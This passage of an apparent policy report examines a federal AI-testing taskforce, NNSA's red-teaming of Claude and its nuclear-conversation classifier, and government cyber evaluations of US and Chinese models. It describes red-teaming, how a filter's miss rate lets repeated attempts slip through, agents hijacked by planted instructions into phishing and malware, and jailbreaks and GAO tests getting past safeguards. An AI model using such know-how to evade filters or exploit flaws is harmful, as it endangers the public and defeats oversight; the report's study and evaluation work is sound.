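The taskforce is essentially a coordinating group chaired by CAISI. CAISI can call meetings, suggest tests and collect results, but as an office in the Commerce Department it has no authority over the NSA or the Energy Department. If a member declines to lend an expert or share a finding, CAISI can ask again or take the matter to the Commerce secretary or the White House.

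The taskforce's representatives seem to have stayed in their own agencies. PNNL described Baweja and Hodas by their jobs at the laboratory and wrote that they would represent it on the taskforce. In May 2026, NIST called the taskforce a "CAISI-convened" group of experts from different agencies. That description is better than Defense One's, which placed the group "within" AISI and makes it sound like a division of the institute.

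NIST does not appear to have published a charter for the taskforce, so outsiders don't know how an agency joins, how often the group meets or what happens when members disagree about a model. The taskforce may not need a charter, because federal rules require one for many advisory committees that include people from outside government but exempt groups whose work is mainly operational. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that a separate body with a similar name, the White House's AI task force, had formally adopted a charter that October.

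The public record does not show any staff who work only for the taskforce. NIST names an organization, not a person, as the chair, and CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026, a new director lost the job within days. A successor resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as the center's acting director, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. It is unclear who, if anyone, has had time to run the taskforce during these changes.

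The center has also developed closer ties to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials now report informally to a White House office.

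If the three officials include the head of the taskforce, the White House could help them get cooperation that a small office in NIST could not get. Supporters of the arrangement told the Associated Press that it might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The same worry would apply to the taskforce's findings if they passed through the center's officials before reaching other agencies.

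The taskforce has no visible budget. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the agency asked Congress for another $16 million and 34 positions for CAISI, on top of a base of $11 million. About $11 million of the increase was for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million was for research and published evaluations. The positions included two senior cyber offense specialists and five AI evaluation scientists, but none had a title that referred to work with other agencies. NIST did not mention the taskforce in its case for the money. Neither did Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, which put the proposed total at $28 million. (The extra million seems to come from an adjustment for inflation.)

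The members probably pay most of the taskforce's costs, since NIST had said that they would lend their own resources. This makes the taskforce cheap to set up but also easy to leave, because an agency short of money or experts could withdraw its people without a vote in Congress or even a public announcement. CAISI has also tried to hire its own experts, and in a December 2025 notice it invited cyber experts, biosecurity experts and biologists to apply. If it fills those jobs, it may need less help from other agencies with unclassified tests, but it would still need them for secret threat information and classified computers.

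In law, the taskforce has little to stand on. It does not appear to have a statute of its own, and NSM-25, the nearest thing it had to a presidential mandate, never named it and is no longer in force. Several proposals in 2026 would have given the center a firmer basis:

- Four senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on February 26 to write CAISI into law, according to MeriTalk. A Senate committee had approved a version of the bill in 2024.
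- In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would do the same and authorize $100 million a year for the center in fiscal years 2027 through 2029, as FedScoop reported.
- A bill text from the House Science Committee (2026), also from June, would require the Commerce Department to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST within 60 days of becoming law. The center's duties would include measuring risks to national and economic security.

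A law of this kind could protect the chair and still leave the taskforce weak. The taskforce would have no legal claim on other agencies' help unless Congress required them to take part, or at least to share their results. More money for CAISI could even make the taskforce less important, because CAISI could then do more of the testing alone.

### What the taskforce has produced

No test report, benchmark or risk assessment under the taskforce's own name appears to be public. Measured against what NIST promised in 2024 and 2026, the evidence is thin:

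- New methods and benchmarks: CAISI has issued guidance on benchmark testing and worked on DualChem with Scale AI, but neither carries the taskforce's name.
- Joint risk assessments: none are public. Any that drew on intelligence about hostile groups would probably be classified.
- Red-teaming exercises: none are public under the taskforce's name. The nearest known example of members working together is the o1 test, for which NIST credited four member agencies but not the taskforce.
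- Model evaluations: NIST credited CAISI with more than 40 by May 2026, without saying how many involved members of the taskforce.
- Distribution of findings: NIST has stated the goal but has not published a list of what the taskforce sent or to whom.

The best evidence that the taskforce was still active is the May 2026 press release, in which NIST wrote that evaluators from across government "may participate in evaluations and regularly provide feedback" through the taskforce. This could mean that evaluators do regularly give feedback, or only that they may. Even if they do, giving feedback on a test is a smaller role than running one. On the March slide, too, CAISI is the "central hub" for testing, and the taskforce is a group that CAISI leads.

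A coordinating group can be useful without publishing anything. For example, an NSA specialist might spot a flaw in one of CAISI's cyber tests, and the public would see only a better test under CAISI's name. NIST also publishes far fewer evaluations than it conducts. In its budget request, it forecast publishing four reports on rapid tests of frontier models in 2027, or eight with extra money, while CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. On December 5, 2026, none of the 20 summaries on NIST's page of AI news mentioned the taskforce, but each was only a sentence or two long and could easily have left it out.

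In the summer of 2026, the center stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. The center continued to issue general guidance that autumn, including the practices for incidents with AI agents and the draft on measuring uplift.

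## Nuclear and radiological testing by the Energy Department

The Energy Department leads nuclear and radiological testing because NNSA, its nuclear weapons agency, employs people who are legally allowed to know which answers are dangerous. In other fields, a company can hire its own experts to evaluate a model. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defense rated how much the model had helped them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A company could also hire a retired weapon designer, but the designer could not legally tell it which of a model's answers about a bomb were right, because much of that knowledge is Restricted Data.

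A language model trained on public text could in principle produce secret nuclear weapons information. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes how an undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute. If a model produced such a design, its developer's staff, without clearances, would struggle to tell whether it was sound. If they worked that out for themselves, their notes might count as Restricted Data.

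Anthropic has admitted to a gap of this kind. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its higher threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but with less confidence than it wanted. Anthropic wrote that it had a limited understanding of who might build such weapons and which abilities would help them, partly because of "information access restrictions". In summarizing its judgment, the company relied mainly on biology tests, although the threshold also covered nuclear weapons.

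### What the department planned and what it is known to have

In NSM-25, Biden ordered automated tests, red-teaming, secure transfer of models and 30-day evaluations. There is more public evidence of the red-teaming than of the others. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment.

There is also good evidence that companies' models can be run on classified computers. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and it told Axios in November 2024 that it believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. In August 2025, NNSA (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, was running OpenAI's latest reasoning models. The laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year. NNSA said the purpose was national-security research,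 so this is not evidence that Los Alamos tested OpenAI's models for dangers, but a laboratory that can run a company's model on a classified computer has solved much of the transfer problem.

There is no public information on whether NNSA has the automated tests or has ever met the 30-day limit. NNSA would have good reason to keep a nuclear exam secret, since a reader could learn what matters in a weapon from the choice of questions alone.

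The Claude tests were slow by the memorandum's standard, but they missed no deadline because they began before Biden signed it. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the pilot program in which NNSA red-teamed it was due to run through February 2025. The public therefore had access to the model for months while NNSA was still testing it for nuclear risks.

It is also unclear which laboratories do the testing. Anthropic thanked the department's national laboratories without naming any. NNSA's three weapons laboratories are the most likely, but that is an inference.

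### From secret red-teaming to an unclassified filter

NNSA's partnership with Anthropic, which began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, is the best-documented case of testing AI models for nuclear risks. Wendin Smith, the agency's senior official for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, spoke for NNSA about the partnership, which suggests that the main concern was terrorists and states seeking their first weapon. Anthropic did not disclose what the red-teamers found and said only that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests.

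In August 2025, the partners announced their classifier for nuclear-related conversations, which the public could examine a little more closely. It works much like a spam filter. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the aim as distinguishing a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets.

The partners had to share knowledge from a classified setting without revealing classified information. NNSA first used its red-teaming to list risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic, whose policy and safeguards teams then used it to build the classifier.

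The indicators are not public. In principle, NNSA could use them to give Anthropic its judgment about conversations by describing what a user seems to be trying to do, without confirming any technical fact.

Secrecy also complicated testing the classifier. NNSA could not share classified examples, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so the partners used synthetic prompts. NNSA supplied some example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate test cases. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and the partners repeated the process.

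A drawback of this method is that Anthropic's engineers can see that a conversation matches an indicator but may not know why the indicator matters. If weapons experts start to worry about a new subject, or users find an approach the list does not cover, the engineers cannot safely extend the list on their own. The filter will gradually go out of date unless NNSA keeps updating it.

### What zero false alarms can prove

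Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms on the benign ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. The only errors were misses, which made up 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts, so about 73 percent of the prompts (3.8/5.2) were concerning. In a set of 300, that makes about 219 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 81 benign ones.

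A classifier that raises no false alarms on 81 benign prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *p* of benign conversations, the chance that it flags none of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5 percent and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the "rule of three".

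A false-positive rate of 3.7 percent would produce 37,000 false alarms in a million benign conversations about nuclear matters. If another 100 conversations came from people who want a weapon, the classifier would catch about 95, and Anthropic's reviewers would have to find them among some 37,000 harmless ones.

The true rate may be much lower. The table shows how much that would matter, still assuming 100 dangerous conversations per million benign ones. The last column shows how many benign prompts the classifier would have to pass without a false alarm to rule out a higher rate.

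| True false-alarm rate | False alarms per million benign conversations | Share of alarms that are real | Benign test prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 1 in 390 | 81 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 106 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | About half | 30,000 |

So a test with 3,000 benign prompts would have been far more informative than one with 81. Generating the extra prompts would have been easy, but NNSA's experts would have had to check many more labels.

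The million conversations in this example are all about nuclear matters, but Anthropic says such conversations are rare. If one in every thousand conversations with Claude touched on the subject, a million conversations would include 1,000 nuclear ones, and the limit would be 37 false alarms among them, few enough for a small team to review by hand.

The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resembled real conversations and that Anthropic had not already used them to improve the classifier. The first assumption turned out to be doubtful. The second is uncertain because Anthropic refined the classifier between rounds and did not report whether the final figures came from new prompts. If it reused old ones, the true false-alarm rate could be above 3.7 percent.

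The detection rate is less uncertain because the test included a larger number of concerning prompts, about 219, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 91 to 97 percent. Whether that rate is good enough depends on what the company does when the classifier flags a prompt. If the classifier only blocked answers, a user who made 20 independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one past it. If a flag instead led someone to look at the account, the same user would almost certainly be noticed. In practice, the attempts would not be independent, since a user who found wording that worked could use it again.

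### What happened in live use

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It soon raised false alarms, flagging some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East that had brought nuclear weapons into the news. Anthropic had suggested, based on the synthetic test, that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. The live results show that the perfect score came partly from the test being too easy. Synthetic prompts tend to be clearly harmful or clearly harmless, whereas real users may ask about nuclear weapons because of something in the news.

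Anthropic corrected these mistakes with hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that people were discussing current events. This second stage weakens the objection about false alarms. If it cleared 99 percent of the harmless conversations that the first stage flagged, 37,000 false alarms would become 370. Anthropic has not published the actual percentage or the false-alarm rate in live traffic.

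The classifier also caught some deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were doing routine tests and did not know the company had deployed it. This was a fairer trial than the synthetic one because nobody had written the prompts with the classifier in mind. Still, a red-teamer who uses openly alarming prompts is probably easier to catch than a spy who poses as a student. Anthropic gave no example of the classifier catching a real attempt at misuse.

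### How large is the danger?

One reason to doubt the filter's value is that information may not be the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. Phillips got a design from public sources half a century ago, but a design is useless without nuclear material, which is scarce, closely guarded, and not something a chatbot can supply. On this view, the filter that NNSA and Anthropic built addresses the least important part of the problem.

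A group or state might already have nuclear material, or a plan to get it, but lack the skill to build a weapon. Radiological weapons need no nuclear explosion, and the radioactive sources for them are much more common than bomb material because hospitals and industry use them.

The most relevant public experiment supports this distinction. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights tested a model before its release. They asked non-experts to write attack plans for scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One group worked with only public tools such as a search engine on the first day, then revised its plans with the model on the second. Another group had the model from the start, and a third never had it. Experts graded the plans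 without knowing which group had written them.

The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. In other fields, experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as those of an expert teacher, but the researchers could not confirm that the model had made the plans materially better. A red team that assessed only the quality of the instructions might therefore have overestimated the danger.

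The nuclear result has little bearing on whether a model would help a trained physicist design a weapon, the question NNSA's weapon scientists are best placed to answer. Participants were allowed to have taken at most two courses in nuclear science, and many may have taken none, because the researchers set no minimum. They planned how to obtain material and move it across a border, not how to build a weapon. No one carried out any of the plans, so even the radiological finding applies only to planning.

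States pose another kind of risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), an article for the journal *Risk Analysis*, models a technological race between hiding a nuclear weapons program and detecting one. Its ten-year risk estimates assume 0.05 attempts a year to break out and acquire a weapon, or one every 20 years on average. If attempts occur at random, that assumed rate gives about a 39 percent chance of at least one in a decade. A filter on Claude would probably do little against such a program, because a government can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no company sees the conversations.

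Some critics think using AI to license nuclear facilities is a more pressing danger than people using it to build bombs. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticizes the use of generative AI to speed up licensing for both civil and military facilities. An error in a safety analysis could cause unintended harm, and a classifier that looks for would-be bomb makers would not detect it.

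### Is the filter worth having?

Even if the danger is real, the filter covers only one company's products, and in 2025 it covered only part of that company's traffic. Someone whose request Claude refused could try another chatbot. Safeguards in general also remain unreliable. In November 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had developed detailed plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the safeguards on all four. That finding concerns terrorist attacks in general and is not a test of the nuclear classifier, but it is a reason not to assume that a company's filter works.

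Outsiders also cannot judge the indicators. If NNSA left out an important sign of weapons work, a test built from its own example prompts would probably leave it out too, and the classifier would still score well. The red-teamers' prompts are a partial check, since Anthropic's staff wrote them separately. Cleared experts who did not help write the list could provide a stronger check by trying to get around it.

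The filter's burden is arguably small compared with the harm it might prevent. It can be useful even if it can't stop a foreign government, because less capable people need the most help from a chatbot and are also the most likely to ask for it clumsily. The filter may also help legitimate users, because a company that couldn't tell weapons questions from reactor questions might refuse both, including a nuclear engineering student's homework. These are persuasive reasons to keep such a filter, but not to treat its 96 percent score as a measure of safety.

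### Other companies and the dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic offered its approach to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, hoping they would build similar safeguards with NNSA. The forum now has a group working on shared threat models, tests and protections for nuclear and radiological risks. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the forum will publish material from this work only after careful expert review, because publication could draw attention to dangerous ideas. No other developer appears to have announced that it uses the classifier or has built its own with NNSA, though one could have done so privately.

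NNSA's work with Anthropic became uncertain in early 2026. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, after the company refused to give the Defense Department unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude to fire weapons without human involvement or for domestic mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

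The effect of that review on the nuclear partnership is not public. Anthropic already had the indicators, so it could keep running the classifier without the government, but it could not easily get new indicators. NNSA could not properly red-team Claude if its staff had to stop using it. The episode showed that a dispute over military use of a model can interrupt a voluntary partnership's work on terrorist misuse.

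Nuclear risk has also become less visible in Anthropic's own publications. The threshold in the February 2026 system card covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By September, the thresholds in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 covered only chemical and biological weapons, and the card had no separate nuclear section. The company may have decided that the nuclear risk was small, or that the government should judge it.

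Other developers agreed to classified testing that spring. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would oversee tests of models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Nuclear tests could be part of this arrangement, but the announcement does not prove that NNSA has tested any of the three companies' models.

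Congress has considered making the Energy Department's role permanent. The ATOMIC Act, a bill from Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, would have the department's national laboratories test advanced models for nuclear risks before public release. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to developers that had spent $2 billion on AI in five years or trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. The bill matters more now that Trump has rescinded NSM-25, which had put the department in charge of this testing. The Atomic Energy Act still gives the department a practical claim to the work, but it does not require companies to hand over their models.

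The bill lists generating Restricted Data as one kind of "AI nuclear incident". A company might be unable to recognize such an incident, because the information needed to confirm it is secret. Maloy's legislative assistant, Andrew Caprio, described the bill as research and said that it was "not putting guardrails" on the technology.

### The taskforce's part

No published source appears to credit the taskforce with any of this nuclear work. Anthropic credits NNSA and the national laboratories for the classifier, and the red-teaming behind it began seven months before AISI set up the taskforce.

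The public evidence shows only a direct partnership between NNSA and a company, but the taskforce could still have helped later. NNSA belongs to it through the Energy Department, and could have used its meetings to share nuclear findings or to explain how it had turned secret knowledge into an unclassified list. Biologists and cyber specialists in other agencies might find that method useful.

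## Cyber testing before June 2026

There is far more public evidence from hacking tests than from nuclear ones, because testers can build practice targets without using secrets, and a program can check whether an attack worked. AISI published cyber scores for two American models in late 2024, and CAISI later did the same for several Chinese models. Many of the tests were "capture the flag" challenges, which come from hacking contests. The designer hides a string of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program or network, and the contestant submits the flag to prove the attack worked.

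### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

AISI and the UK institute tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet shortly before its release in October 2024. Each ran its own cyber tests (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level contests. Claude worked as an agent on a Linux computer with standard security tools. It had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and AISI counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Claude solved 13 challenges (32.5 percent). The comparison models were the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and the best of them solved 14.

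The UK institute used 47 challenges, including 32 private ones that models were unlikely to have seen in training. Experts graded each by the skill a person would need to solve it. Claude solved 90 percent of the 29 challenges suited to a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security. It solved 36 percent of the 14 at "apprentice" level, which required the skills of someone with one to three years in the field. The earlier Claude had solved 82 percent at the non-expert level and 29 percent at the apprentice level.

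The institute's experts then helped Claude with some challenges it had failed. In one, it found two of the three flaws but could not complete the main part of the attack, even with hints. In another, the tester supplied the strategy and some skeleton code, but Claude still failed to write a working exploit. The model might have helped a beginner, but it could not replace a skilled attacker.

The two institutes warned that users might get more out of Claude than they did, because they had tested it only briefly and spent far less than human experts would have cost. They also declined to judge whether Claude was safe to release. The taskforce cannot have taken part, because AISI published the results the day before announcing the taskforce.

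The o1 test followed in December, with the upgraded Claude among the comparison models. o1 solved 18 Cybench challenges, or 45 percent, while the two best comparison models each solved 14. It solved every challenge the others did, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. The four-challenge lead could be due to chance. If two equally good models got different results on four challenges, there would be a one-in-eight chance that the same model solved all four.

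o1 did worse than Claude on the UK institute's challenges, with 79 percent against 90 at the non-expert level. At the apprentice level, NIST gives 36 percent for o1 and 46 for Claude. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives the same figures in its results but 46 percent for both models in its summary.

The copy of o1 that the testers received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but warned that a better version might score higher. The UK institute said it did not have time to find the upper limit of o1's abilities.

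Specialists from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of the Cybench attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the models might do in real attacks. The technical report does not include their conclusions. Neither institute credited the taskforce.

None of the five models in the o1 test solved a challenge that had taken the first human team to solve it more than 75 minutes. By July 2026, the most capable models could complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in six or seven of ten attempts. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

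### The evaluations of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the American models' lead was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI published detailed cyber scores that December, when it added Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to the comparison. In 2026, CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026), GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026) and, jointly with the UK institute, Kimi K3.

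| Evaluation | Chinese model | Cyber benchmark | Its score | Leading US score in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Cybench | 40.0% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| | | CVE-Bench | 36.7% | 66.7% (Opus 4) |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench | 40.0% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| | | CVE-Bench | 50.5% | 66.7% (Opus 4) |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimate) | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
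| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 70.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| | | ExploitBench | 21.4% | 57.2% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench | 32.2% | 76.2% (average of several models) |

In CVE-Bench, a model has to exploit a known flaw in real software. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult challenges from a platform at Arizona State University. ExploitBench covers 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a model earns partial credit for each stage it completes on the way to full control.

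CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber. That fits the models' identical scores on Cybench but not their scores on CVE-Bench, where Kimi was almost 14 points ahead.

CAISI also tested how well the models resisted attack. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those using the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their working material. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. Senator Budd's office (2026) later cited CAISI's DeepSeek work as a way to help developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms.

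GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek, and none of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. The model also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to develop an exploit when CAISI presented the work as an ordinary agent task.

### Objections to the method

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in the models. Hartford has a point, because an agent that follows instructions planted by a third party is poorly defended, but was not necessarily built to spy.

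The comparison of safeguards was also uneven. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded files instead of using the company's own service. CAISI did the same with GLM-5.2, but tested the American models' safeguards with their developers' filters switched on. It acknowledged that the Chinese companies' services might give different results. Testing the downloaded models is still the right way to judge misuse, because users can run them without filters.

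V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old in DeepSeek's own results, but eight months behind the frontier in CAISI's evaluation. CAISI said it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which answers the suspicion that it picked tests DeepSeek would fail. But the eight-month figure covers five fields, only one of which is cyber, and V4's cyber score is an estimate from a subset of the challenges.

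To make the estimate, CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives the chance that a model solves a task as σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Other models' results show how hard each task is, so CAISI can estimate a new model's θ from the tasks it has tried and predict its score on the rest. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher should solve it ten times in eleven. The method assumes that each model has a single level of ability, so it could be badly wrong about a model that is good at cryptography but poor at attacking websites.

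Kimi K3's overall cyber estimate is based only on ExploitBench because the way the model was hosted limited what the testers could run. Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the testers also did not name the American models behind the 76.2 percent average. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in this evaluation but 21.4 percent in CAISI's own report about two weeks earlier.

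What Kimi K3 can already do may matter more to defenders than how far it trails the American models. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days. Attackers could then run it privately, and if it were capable enough for their purposes, the existence of a better American model would make little difference to them.

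### Why NIST lists these evaluations separately

In its March 2026 slides, NIST listed "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese models separately from national-security evaluations. For the national-security evaluations, CAISI coordinates other agencies and assesses what models could do in the cyber, chemical and biological fields. NIST linked the rapid evaluations to a different line in the AI Action Plan, one that calls for research on Chinese models and for publishing the results where appropriate.

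The two programs also have different purposes. An evaluation of DeepSeek mainly shows how far China is behind and whether an American business would be wise to use the model. A national-security evaluation is meant to find out what an attacker could do with a model, including an American one, and may require another agency's secret knowledge. CAISI can download an open-weight Chinese model without permission, which makes it easier to work quickly and publish the results. To test an unreleased American model, it needs the developer's cooperation, and it usually shares the results in confidence.

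NIST does not credit the taskforce with any of the five evaluations of Chinese models. The closest link is that CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek evaluation used some private benchmarks CAISI had built with universities and "other federal agencies". Those agencies may have been taskforce members, but NIST did not name them.

### Classified testing at the NSA

Biden had ordered the NSA's AI Security Center to be ready to run classified cyber tests by February 2025. The center does not appear to have named any model it tested before June 2026, or to have published a benchmark or score. It could have good reasons, since a classified test might use flaws that software makers have not fixed yet or compare a model with the NSA's own hacking tools, and publishing the details could expose either.

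The public evidence concerns the NSA as a whole. Its specialists helped review o1 on public challenges that did not require a classified system. Nextgov's report on CAISI's May 2026 agreements for classified testing does not mention the NSA. Most reports about the NSA's own testing concern one model, Claude Mythos, and do not make clear whether the agency's AI Security Center did the work.

### Claude Mythos

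Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. The company said Mythos had found serious flaws by the thousand, and that all the major browsers and operating systems had at least one. Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) reported that people had overlooked some of them for decades. Anthropic gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing flaws before attackers could exploit them. Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business joined, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* (2026).

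The UK institute published the first government results. It called Mythos "a step up over previous frontier models", according to the text in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A month later, it tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that this version also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

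CAISI said less publicly about its testing. Invezz's *US agencies quietly test Anthropic's new model despite Trump ban* (2026) reported in mid-April that a Commerce Department unit was testing the model's hacking ability. In July, CAISI published some of its scores for Mythos in the GLM-5.2 report, which used Mythos as a comparison model. With the developers' filters switched off, Mythos scored 57.2 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better on the contest challenges of CTF-Archive-Diamond, scoring 70.5 percent to Mythos's 65.6.

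Mythos stood out when models had to turn flaws in a real browser engine into working attacks. If CAISI had relied on contest challenges alone, it might have concluded that Mythos was unexceptional. These results also cast doubt on whether a single number can describe a model's cyber ability.

The NSA was interested in what Mythos could do for its own work. *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reported that the agency was looking for flaws in Microsoft software and comparing Mythos with its other tools. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) said that by June, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use the model in offensive operations. Trying out a tool can reveal a lot about its dangers, but the NSA would want to know whether Mythos helps its own experts, who are much more skilled than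 most attackers.

At a Senate hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. An official told SecurityWeek that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours in a test through Project Glasswing, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

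The two accounts differ on an important point, because finding a flaw and using it to break in are separate steps. A model might find a faulty line of code in minutes, but an attacker would still need to reach the system, which is normally cut off from the public internet. Even the official's version is worrying for the people who defend those systems. The Next Web (2026) similarly treated the result as a demonstration of speed, not as evidence of a breach.

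Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21 that CISA was not among the more than 40 organizations with access to Mythos, while the NSA was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities. By late June, CISA was testing Mythos too, according to The Next Web.

All three agencies belonged to the taskforce, but no source reports that it tested Mythos or arranged access. CAISI may have shared its findings with CISA through the taskforce while CISA lacked the model. But CISA, the member most directly responsible for civilian cyber defense, went without access for at least two weeks, which would be odd if the taskforce had been the main route for this testing.

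Mythos changed the debate by making the danger concrete. In 2024, testers were asking whether a model could match an apprentice at contest puzzles. Now Mythos's developer was withholding the model because it could find real flaws, and the government wanted to both use it and guard against it. Delay also became riskier, since defenders with early access could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Within a month of the Mythos announcement, the administration was considering an order on testing models before release.

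### Why cyber scores are hard to read

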